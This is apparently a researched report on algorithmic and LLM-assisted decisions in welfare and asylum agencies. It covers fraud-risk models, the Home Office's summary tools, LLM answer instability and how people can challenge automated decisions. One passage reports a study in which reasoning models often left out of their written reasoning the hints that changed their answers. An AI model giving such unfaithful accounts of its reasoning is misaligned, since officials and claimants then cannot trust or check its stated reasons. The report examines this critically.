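DWP made a better comparison for its advances model. It sends staff some low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones and doesn't tell them the scores. Requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the random sample. DWP says this sample combines high- and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably it took the same fraction of each group or weighted the results, because an unweighted sample split half and half would have at least half the fraud rate of the flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

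Even with a ratio of 2.9, the share of flags that were right depends on how common fraud was. If 1% of all requests were fraudulent, 2.9% of flags would be right, and if 20% were, 58% would be. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. DWP paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. The typical delay for honest applicants was also fairly short, with a median of one day, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they need money quickly.

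To find out whether the new model is worth using, DWP could divide 30,000 reviews equally among claims selected by the model, by experienced caseworkers and at random. Reviewers would not know how each claim had been selected, and would count errors the same way in all three groups. DWP could then compare the money recovered and the number of people reviewed needlessly in each group. If the model did no better than chance, random selection would be cheaper and would spread the burden more evenly. But if as few as 2% of claims contained errors, giving up a good model would mean missing most of the errors it could have found.

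### Does secrecy stop people from gaming the model?

DWP says some of the new model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* quotes DWP's reason for not publishing trial results for the advances model, which was that fraudsters could use the information. DWP also withheld details in 17 fields of its public record of the advances model, citing crime prevention. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

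The argument is reasonable for some information. If people knew that the heating agency's model counted changes in income and reviewed every claim that scored above 0.30, a dishonest claimant could work out how many changes to report. But it is hard to see how a fraudster could use the share of flags that are correct, or the number of people in their fifties whom the model wrongly flags. Claimants also can't use their age to lower their scores unless they lie about it, and DWP can easily check it.

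Publishing such results can also reveal faults. Before the summer of 2024, DWP told Parliament, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that screening its models for bias had "not identified any areas of concern". A year later, its published analysis showed that the advances model was working poorly for older applicants. The two statements may cover different data, so the first may have been right when DWP made it, but outsiders had no figures to check it against.

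An agency can let an independent body inspect the details it has good reason to keep secret, as DWP did with the citizens' rights watchdog. It can also review some claims at random, so that even a fraudster who knew every weight in the model could not be sure of avoiding review.

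## Can large language models read files and draft decisions reliably?

The models that select benefit claims for review use facts that someone has already put into columns. Much of what officials read is free text, such as interview transcripts, doctors' letters and policy manuals. An LLM can process this text and write about it, so agencies now use software for parts of a decision that used to require a person to read the file.

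### Five tasks in one case

In an asylum claim, an LLM could do any of five jobs:

| Task | What the LLM produces | An error it could introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the file | One page about a 50-page interview | Omits the second of two arrests |
| Find policy | A short answer about the applicant's country | Omits an exception |
| Extract facts | A list of dates, places and names | Gives the date of release as the date of arrest |
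| Recommend an outcome | "Grant" or "refuse" | Would give the opposite answer on another run |
| Draft the reasons | The text of the decision letter | Argues well for the wrong result |

An official can check an extracted date in seconds if the tool shows where it came from, but has to read the whole transcript to find what a summary left out, and the summary was supposed to save that work.

Suppose an applicant describes two arrests in her interview and the summary mentions only the first. The official reads the summary, then skims the transcript with that version in mind. Later, a statement from her lawyer mentions both arrests. The official concludes that she changed her account and invented the second arrest to strengthen her claim, and refuses the claim for that reason.

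This differs from the usual kind of automation bias because the tool gave no advice to follow. The official weighed the evidence and would honestly tell a reviewer that the decision was independent. The refusal letter would cover the applicant's credibility without mentioning the summary.

### What the Home Office measured

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, has two LLM tools for asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other finds and summarises policy on applicants' countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools, run between May and December 2024, each with a comparison group.

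Officials with the summary tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, so the comparison group must have taken about 72 minutes. Officials with the policy tool saved 37 minutes per case. These figures are rough because participants logged their own cases and the Home Office chose offices that were available.

Specialists read every summary before the officials did and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but the pilot therefore couldn't show what happens when an official relies on a bad summary.

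The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without each tool, but it did not publish the size of the sample. The summary pilot logged only 429 cases, 95 of them in the comparison group. Even if reviewers had checked them all, chance could have produced a difference of about 11 percentage points in the share they judged satisfactory. The pilot could therefore have missed a fairly large fall in quality.

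That calculation assumes about half of decisions are satisfactory, which is roughly right. The borders inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework* examined the Home Office's own quality checks for the year to October 2025. Reviewers rated 54% of decisions satisfactory. In another 40%, they found serious flaws but thought the outcome was correct. They put the remaining 6% in the lowest category, mostly because the outcome was probably wrong. With a baseline this low, a tool could make mistakes and still improve decisions, but the pilot was too small to show whether it did.

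None of the officials the Home Office interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, and the official in the example of the two arrests would have said the same.

### Where do the 23 minutes come from?

According to an April 2026 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), officials must still read all the evidence before deciding an asylum claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the pilot measured the reduction in time spent on the transcript. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

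This is probably too strong, since an outline can help someone read a long document faster. Many officials have also met the applicant. In the inspectorate's survey of 252 decision-makers, 73% said their unit always or often had the same official interview the applicant and decide the claim. Officials who conducted the interview mainly need a reminder and have some chance of noticing that an arrest is missing, but an official who takes over a colleague's case has much less chance of noticing.

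The pilot's summaries also gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source in a transcript that could run to 50 pages or more.

### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the policy tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, says both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

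Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 of them (22%) failed. Another 139 passed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or that someone had flagged, and 30 of them (15% of the original sample) failed that review.

These figures are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9% because the tests were different. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. After the rollout, according to a Home Office reply reported by Illingworth, a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers the omission of important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A summary that left out the second arrest could pass if the reviewer still found it useful. The new figures may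 therefore exclude many of the most important errors, and they don't show whether the tool has got worse.

The campaigners also object that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this percentage relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases, not a count of summaries. The percentage matters less than it seems to, because if the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 16% and 28%, whether there were 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But a sample of this size can easily miss rare errors. An error in one of every 500 summaries would have about a two-thirds chance of not appearing in the sample, yet it would affect 140 people in 70,000.

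The policy tool gets less scrutiny. A minister told Parliament, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that specialists were continuing to test it, but the testing had stopped by August 2026. The inspectorate found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied".

It isn't clear that the tools have made the system faster either. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing and changes in policy could explain both. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the inspectorate is considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

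### Drafting and policy advice

Some officials use chatbots without permission. The inspectorate found that asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. In its survey, 38 of the 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones.

Immigration judges who hear appeals may use a restricted version of Copilot. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that it can summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues and put them into a template for the decision. Judges may not use it to analyse evidence. But if the list leaves out an issue, the template has no heading for it, and the judge has to notice the omission unprompted.

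Judges can also ask the tool whether a draft decision deals with everything in the evidence and the summaries of each side's arguments. This could catch things a tired judge forgot. The check would be much less useful if the tool compared the draft only with a summary, because it would miss anything the summary left out.

Chatbots have also made mistakes about who qualifies for benefits. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested LLMs with more than 22,000 prompts about public services and compared the answers with official sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer. One wrongly stated that a person raising a child whose parents had died could get Guardian's Allowance only if the child had died. An official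 would probably spot an error that absurd, but a plausible one about an income limit would be harder to spot. The test included several small or older models, so it is a poor guide to the best current ones.

### Why can the same file get two answers?

An LLM gives every possible next word a score z and converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. T is the *temperature*, which controls how much chance matters. Suppose only two words are possible, with a 55% probability for "grant" and 45% for "refuse" when T is 1. When T is 0.1, the probability of "grant" rises to 88%. When T is 0, the software always picks the word with the highest score.

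A temperature of zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but often it doesn't. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result. For example, many programs calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. If two words have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest rounding as one possible cause, along with differences between the servers that handle requests.

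In one study, researchers asked three models 500 legal questions, 20 times each, with the temperature set to zero. Each question came from an American appeal in which the judges had split two to one. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

These percentages don't measure how often two runs would disagree. If a model favours one side in 14 runs out of 20, two further runs will disagree about 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If it does so in 19 out of 20, they will disagree about 10% of the time. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose cases that had divided the judges. Two judges drawn at random from a panel that split two to one will disagree two times out of three, so the models look consistent by comparison, but only because of how the cases were chosen.

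The models are old, but the Home Office's tools reportedly use one of them, GPT-4o. The most consistent model, Claude 3.5, agreed with the court on 53% of answers, little better than a coin toss.

An agency could run the model several times and take the majority answer. If 70% of runs recommend granting a claim, the majority of five runs will recommend it 84% of the time. This reduces noise but can make bias worse. If granting the claim is wrong, voting raises the error rate on that claim from 70% to 84%.

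Repeating the same prompt reveals only some of the variation in a model's answers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes *sampling stability* (agreement between runs of one prompt) from *perturbation stability* (agreement when irrelevant details change). The second matters because two officials who ask about the same claim will seldom use the same words. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that LLMs give unstable answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and urges caution about using the models to interpret the law.

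The order of the documents in a file can also affect how well a model uses them. Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models of the time made better use of facts at the beginning or end of a long text than of those in the middle. Newer models handle long texts better, but an agency can easily shuffle the documents in a file to test whether their order still affects its own tool's output.

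The best current models are much more reliable, though not perfectly so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. These rates probably understate how well the models do on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

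Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve mixed documents such as drawings, charts and spreadsheets. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for agencies because their files contain scans, photographs and forms. Most benefit claims should be easier than these tasks, though, each of which would take an expert three to eight hours.

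Finally, a supplier may update the model. The agency can stay on an old version to keep its results comparable, but then it misses the improvements. If it switches, its earlier evaluation no longer describes the tool its staff use, and two people with identical cases may get different results because they applied in different months. Illingworth notes that no published government document names the model behind the asylum tools, so outsiders can't tell whether the Home Office still uses the one it piloted.

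### Do the written reasons explain the result?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to compare pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. When the models upheld a restriction in a commercial speech case, for instance, they wrote that it went no further than necessary, and when they struck it down they wrote the opposite.

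The facts and the law were identical in both runs, so neither can explain why the result changed. The cause was probably something like a rounding difference, which no decision letter would mention. The letter's reasons may still be a good argument for the result, but they don't show that the model would reach it again.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested more directly whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In an agency, a comparable hint might be a previous official's note that the applicant is "difficult".

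Officials also write reasons that leave out what influenced them. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study released fewer people after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, which a judge is unlikely to give as a reason. Officials, too, can reach a sound result with poor reasoning, as in the asylum decisions that reviewers found seriously flawed but correct in outcome.

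Writing a decision can change an official's mind. Someone who has decided to refuse a claim may struggle to explain the refusal, go back to the transcript and find that the evidence supports the applicant. If an LLM drafts a fluent refusal, the official never has that difficulty. Nobody seems to have measured how often writing changes a decision, but the possibility is a good reason to have officials write at least the main findings before they see a draft.

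One advantage LLMs have over officials is that an agency can remove a note from a file and rerun the model, whereas an official can't forget the note and decide the case again. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs with the note about the "difficult" applicant and in 30 of 100 runs without it. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the note affects the result regardless of the model's written reasons.

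### Dividing the work between an LLM, coded rules and an official

Under one proposed remedy, the LLM extracts the facts and cites a passage for each, coded rules apply the law, and an official decides the remaining questions. In the invented heating-grant case, the LLM would find five facts in Ms Varga's documents: her age, household size, household income, whether the dwelling is her main home, and how she heats it. The rules would use these to calculate the grant.

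A simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that each passage the LLM quotes appears word for word in the file. Coded rules apply the law consistently and leave a trace of each step, so the agency doesn't have to rely on an explanation that an LLM wrote afterwards.

The LLM would still make extraction errors. If it gets each fact right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five facts will be right in about 90% of claims. Not every error would change the grant, but an official would need to check the cited passages to find those that did.

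Extraction can also vary from run to run. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that splits court judgments into legal issues and extracts the citations for each. The researchers ran it twice on 50 judgments, and it found the same issues in only 30 of them. The citations differed as much between the two runs as between the model and human annotators. A benefits agency can expect smaller differences when extracting simple facts such as someone's age, which are easier to find than the issues in a judgment.

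An agency could run every extraction twice and send such differences to an official. If each run misses an important fact 5% of the time and the misses are independent, both runs will miss it in 0.25% of cases. But if a faint scan causes both misses, the second run won't help. An omitted fact also has no citation for the official to check.

A correct quotation can still lead to the wrong result. If the LLM accurately copied the son's one-off bonus from a bank statement, the rules would still lead to a refusal of the grant. An official who opened the cited page might question whether to count the bonus, but one with 80 claims to approve that day might not open it. A correct citation also wouldn't help if someone had coded the income limit wrongly.

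*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes using coded law to check explanations after a decision. Its system compares the reasons California gave people for food benefit decisions with an encoded version of the statute. This could expose a refusal based on a rule that doesn't exist. But the system also extracts the facts of each case automatically from published appeal decisions, so an extraction error could make a lawful refusal look unlawful or hide an unlawful one.

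The work left to officials would probably be the hardest part. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a model on case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. The model could help to show whether families were making progress towards agreed goals, but it missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, and staff most wanted help with those. If software settled 800 of an agency's 1,000 claims, the remaining 200 would include most of the hardship pleas and disputed accounts, and an official who used to decide ten claims a day could not be expected to keep up that rate.

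## Can the person affected see the reasons and test them?

Someone who thinks an agency has made a wrong decision has to find the mistake and persuade somebody to correct it. For that, the person needs five things:

1. to know that the agency used software,
2. to see the data it used about them,
3. to see the rule or factors that the software applied,
4. to get the reasons for the result in their own case, and
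5. to reach a reviewer who can change the result.

How much these help Ms Varga depends on which kind of software refuses her heating grant. Suppose first that the coded rules refuse it because her son's one-off bonus takes the household €30 over the income limit. Now suppose instead that the agency refuses every claim its overpayment model scores above 0.30. Her file lists four income changes in the past year, a self-employed household member and two years without an error, so she gets the same score as Mr Lind, 0.33. But the file is out of date, because her son has since taken a salaried job.

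| What she needs | Coded rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| To know about the software | A sentence in the letter | A sentence in the letter |
| Her data | Income of €1,880, two members | Four income changes, a self-employed member, two years without an error |
| The rule or factors | A limit of €1,850 for two people | Three factors, their weights and the 0.30 threshold |
| The reasons in her case | Income €30 over the limit | Reviewers often found overpayments to households like hers |
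| A reviewer with power to act | Can rule that a single bonus is not monthly income | Can correct the son's job, which lowers the score to 0.14 |

Under the coded rules, she can directly dispute what the law means by monthly income. Under the learned model, she can win by correcting the entry for her son's job, but if he really were self-employed, every entry would be right and she would have little to argue with. Even if she proved that she had reported every cent correctly, her score would still be 0.33, because the formula has no input for that proof.

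A good argument against a decision doesn't help the person affected if the reviewer can't act on it. In Australian aged care, for example, an official who agrees that the computer has set the wrong funding level still has to sign the decision.

### Finding out that software was involved

In January 2026 the OAIC published a review of what 23 Australian agencies tell the public about automated decisions. Statutes allow all 23 to make them. Four said on their websites that they did, nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on automated decisions, and even the four that disclosed their use of automation did not clearly explain how it worked.

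The other 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything. An agency may have permission to automate decisions but not use it, and the OAIC searched websites and news reports instead of asking the agencies. It found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at only a few of them. One calculated fees automatically in its online portal, while its website said only that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. The OAIC's own guidelines had never told agencies to disclose automation, and it plans to correct this.

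Few people will search an agency's website before they receive a refusal, so the refusal letter is a better place to disclose automation. *Contestability*, Australian government guidance on AI, asks agencies to notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an action that significantly affects them, and to explain how they can challenge it. This includes cases where an official merely considered an AI recommendation. However, some people would not count a simple coded rule, such as the one Robodebt used, as AI. The OAIC avoids this gap by asking agencies to disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning.

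### Secret, technical or too complex?

People call software a "black box" for different reasons. An agency may keep its rules secret or publish them in a form that only programmers can read. A model may also be so complex that even its engineers can't state the rule it follows. Greenstein (2021), in *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, attributes the opacity of the systems that courts and agencies use to complexity and legal protection. Publishing the rules ends the secrecy, but a claimant who can't read code also needs an adviser or a plain-language version. If nobody can understand the model, the agency needs a simpler one or some way to probe the one it has.

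Even simple rules are opaque if the agency keeps them secret. Spain's BOSCO program checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish open-government campaign group, built a web app that told people whether they were eligible, and some people the app found eligible reported that BOSCO had refused them. Civio first demanded the program's source code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). The authorities refused to release it, citing intellectual property and personal data, according to the free-software association FSFE (2026).

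In 2019 Civio reported that errors in BOSCO had kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. This is one side's account, because Civio was a party to the dispute, but secrecy made it hard for anyone else to check it. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code, but Civio still didn't have it at the end of the year. Vink's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (2026) reports that Civio is now preparing requests for algorithms used in social security and employment services.

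The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that the state must publish intelligible rules and that officials must apply them as published. A published eligibility rule can be clear while the program that applies it departs from it, and outsiders can't tell without the code or extensive testing. Most applicants couldn't read BOSCO's code, but if one programmer at Civio finds a wrong condition in it, everyone affected can benefit.

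### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. A separate explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, the agency could use the explanation in place of the model. Where the two differ, the person affected gets a false account of the decision. Rudin also disputes that complexity adds much accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts. The bail research partly supports her, because a simple points system achieved most of the improvement that a more flexible model offered.

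The heating agency could turn its overpayment model into a points card without changing any result. A household gets 4 points for each income change, 11 if a member is self-employed and minus 2 for each year without an error, and the agency refuses claims with 22 points or more. Ms Varga has 16 + 11 − 4 = 23. She can do that sum herself and see that without the 11 points from the entry for her son's job, she would have 12 and the agency would not refuse her claim.

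Listing the 11 points on the card doesn't justify them. Even if they reflect real overpayments and not just where reviewers used to look, someone still has to defend refusing a family because other self-employed people were overpaid. Readable models are also less useful for photographs and free text.

### Dividing a score among the facts

An agency that uses a complex model can try to explain individual results. A popular method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It divides a score among the facts that produced it, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a joint gain among the players in a game.

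Suppose a complex model gives Ms Varga a score of 0.34, based on two facts. The software estimates what the model would predict if it knew only some of them:

| Facts the model knows | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Four income changes | 0.16 |
| A self-employed member | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.34 |

If the income changes come first, they add 0.06 and self-employment then adds 0.18. If self-employment comes first, it adds 0.10 and the income changes then add 0.14. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives 0.10 for the income changes and 0.14 for self-employment. Adding these to the starting 0.10 gives 0.34.

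With n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of facts other than i, and v(S) is the model's expected score given only the facts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

The share of 0.14 is an average over orders, so her score wouldn't necessarily fall by 0.14 if her son weren't self-employed. The share also depends on the comparison group. If the agency compared her only with other self-employed households, self-employment would get no share. The shares also don't show whether the entry is correct or the factor is justified.

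LIME, a related method, fits a simple formula to the model's results for cases close to the person's own. If the formula indicates that asking for a bigger loan improves an applicant's chances, the applicant would reasonably suspect a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that such a conflict with common sense shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the conflict is weak evidence that the applicant's own result is wrong.

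### "Approved if your income were €31 lower"

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have produced a different result. Under the coded rules, Ms Varga's explanation could be "approved if your monthly income were €31 lower". This is easy to understand, and the agency can generate it without revealing how the software works. It would also lead her to the bonus, but it wouldn't show whether the law allows the agency to count a bonus as monthly income.

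Under the points card, any of three changes would bring her below 22 points:

- one fewer income change (19 points),
- one more year without an error (21 points), or
- no self-employed member (12 points).

The agency could truthfully send her any of these explanations. If it told her that one more clean year would be enough, she might wait a year and never learn that her file lists the wrong job. Huang and Grote (2026) say in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that advice on how to succeed next time is often useless for challenging the last decision. The agency may also prefer an explanation that doesn't expose its mistake.

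Discrimination is harder still to detect. A model might reject a woman from a minority group but accept her if she were a white man, even though changing only her sex or only her race would make no difference. Someone therefore has to test combinations of characteristics, and ten characteristics can be combined in 1,023 ways. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" scenarios on the model, with a caseworker's help. The limit matters because enough results could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

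For errors in the data, they recommend the much simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether the information is correct. That would have solved Ms Varga's problem without any explanation of the model.

A model may leave out a fact that matters in a particular person's case. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation "you would be low-risk if you weren't vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why it is wrong.

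Freiesleben and colleagues count wrong data, overlooked facts and disagreement between equally good models as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Suppose the agency trains 100 versions of a neural network that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. All are about equally accurate, but 60 would refuse Ms Varga and 40 would accept her. Whichever decision is right on the recorded facts, at least 40 versions are wrong, so a version chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. If all 100 refused her, their agreement would be weaker evidence for the decision than the split is against it, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same old files.

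### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Most experiments on this question test people who use a model's advice, and the results are disappointing. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. Those who saw the weights of a two-factor model were better at working out what it would predict.

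People who could see the model's weights were not better at noticing its mistakes. The model greatly overvalued apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and in the first experiment people who saw the weights were less likely to correct it. The extra detail seems to have distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment. When the screen pointed this out, the difference almost disappeared. People also did better in an experiment where they made their own estimate first. An agency therefore can't assume that officials will check a model just because it is readable enough to check.

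Explanations in words have similar problems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by an LLM didn't make people's decisions more accurate on average. They made people rely more on the AI, and the increase was at least as large when its predictions were wrong as when they were right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not change how often people followed wrong advice, although people rated them as helpful. An agency that only asks its staff whether they like the explanations could easily miss that the explanations don't help them reject wrong advice.

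*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognise that a model was unfair when its bias was direct, but not when the bias came through a related fact. Seeing explanations also made people's decisions less balanced between men and women, perhaps because the explanations made the model's choices seem reasonable.

Ms Varga is better placed to find a mistake than these participants, because she knows what her son does for a living and has a strong motive to look. The experiments are therefore better evidence about officials who oversee a tool than about people who challenge its results.

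### Officials' minds are opaque too

Some critics argue that a right to explanation holds software to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect an official's mind, and an official's written reasons can be as incomplete as an LLM's. Huang and Grote report that some of these critics reject the right altogether, and others want independent institutions to test models as they test medicines.

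An agency can also change one fact in thousands of cases at once and rerun the software. The heating agency could change "self-employed" to "employed" in 10,000 old claims, leave everything else alone and count how many results differ.

Written reasons are useful even if they don't reveal what the official was thinking. If a letter refuses Ms Varga because her income was €1,880, she can check that figure against her bank statements and the limit against the statute. If either is wrong, she has grounds to overturn the refusal. She can also explain the bonus to an official, whereas a fixed model can't consider a fact it has no input for. This may be why most submissions to an Australian consultation, reported in *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), favoured letting people challenge AI decisions through the same processes as human ones, with an emphasis on human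 review.

Suppose tests on a large sample show that a model decides 95% of claims correctly. Among 10,000 claimants, about 500 will get a wrong result, but the tests don't show which 500. Someone who appeals is arguing that she is one of them, so the agency can't answer her by citing the model's 95% accuracy rate.

The tests could help her if the agency published results for different kinds of claim. If the model was wrong in 5% of all claims but 40% of those with a one-off payment, she would have a strong case for a review, though the figure alone wouldn't show that her own refusal was wrong. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) examines how American public defenders use performance tests in a similar way to challenge AI in individual criminal cases.

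Bulk testing finds some faults much better than appeals do. No single applicant could have discovered that Britain's advances model worked poorly for older people. But these tests need answers known to be correct to compare the results with, and for many decisions an agency has only its own past judgements.

Whether a model's good test results are enough depends on what the agency does to the person. An agency can choose people for a brief check at random, without any reason specific to them, so it could also let a well-tested model choose them if their payments continued in the meantime. But it must give the person reasons if it refuses a benefit or demands money back, because it is then making a claim about that particular person. The model's average accuracy can't show that the claim is true.

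### Designing systems that people can challenge

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations, written after a two-day workshop with American officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. It proposes *contestability by design*, in which an agency plans, before it builds or buys a system, how people will challenge the system's decisions. This applies to decision aids as well. If a loan officer has to refuse everyone with a credit score of 580 or less, the software is effectively making the decision.

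Several recommendations correspond to the five needs. Agencies should tell the public before they adopt a system, and tell individuals when it has affected their case. Where a decision could harm people, agencies should choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrets. Agencies should keep records of each version of the software so that they can reproduce a decision when someone appeals. Reproducing a decision would be difficult with an LLM that can give different answers for the same file.

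The most valuable recommendation for Ms Varga is that software should never replace the criteria in the law. If the legal test is whether treatment is medically necessary, a patient must be able to present relevant facts that the software does not use. Likewise, Ms Varga could prove that she had reported her income correctly, even though the model has no input for this.

Landau and colleagues also want agencies to be able to stop using a system that people can't effectively challenge, and to treat a high rate of challenges as a warning. A low rate is less informative, because many people with good grounds never appeal.

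These proposals came from expert discussion, and the workshop recommended that the federal government turn them into binding standards under a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The workshop also recommended testing the appeal process on realistic cases before launch. An agency could go further and randomly send some refused claimants its usual letter and others a letter stating their data, the rule applied and the name of a reviewer. If independent staff then rechecked every refusal, the agency could see which letter helped more people overturn a wrong refusal.

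Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The researchers asked each of them to imagine that a risk model designed for Amsterdam, which the city had not put into use, had flagged their home as an illegal holiday rental. Participants wanted information that would help them understand the result and act on it. They also wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers, get support from other people in the same position and know who was responsible.

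Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design an interface for challenging a welfare-fraud model. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short explanations that took account of how upsetting the information could be for clients.

Interviews and prototypes can show what people want, but not whether more wrong decisions get corrected. Both studies suggest that many people will need help to challenge a decision, however good the explanation is. Landau and colleagues note that free legal services in the United States have very limited capacity, so agencies may have to pay for advisers if they want people to be able to appeal.

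## What does the law require when a computer decides or advises?

Someone who can't persuade an agency to correct a mistake may be able to take the agency to court. Judges mostly apply administrative law that is much older than the software. Under that law, officials may use only the powers the law gives them, must consider the individual case where the law leaves them a choice, and must treat the person affected fairly. Legislatures have added rules on automated decisions and AI, but some of the most important have not yet taken effect.

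### Can software make a legal decision?

A statute usually gives a power to a minister or senior official, who can authorise staff to use it. Because software is not staff, many countries have passed laws that allow it to make decisions. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Germany is more cautious, and since 2017 its law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only where another law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. A German agency could let software calculate Ms Varga's heating grant but not rule on a plea of hardship.

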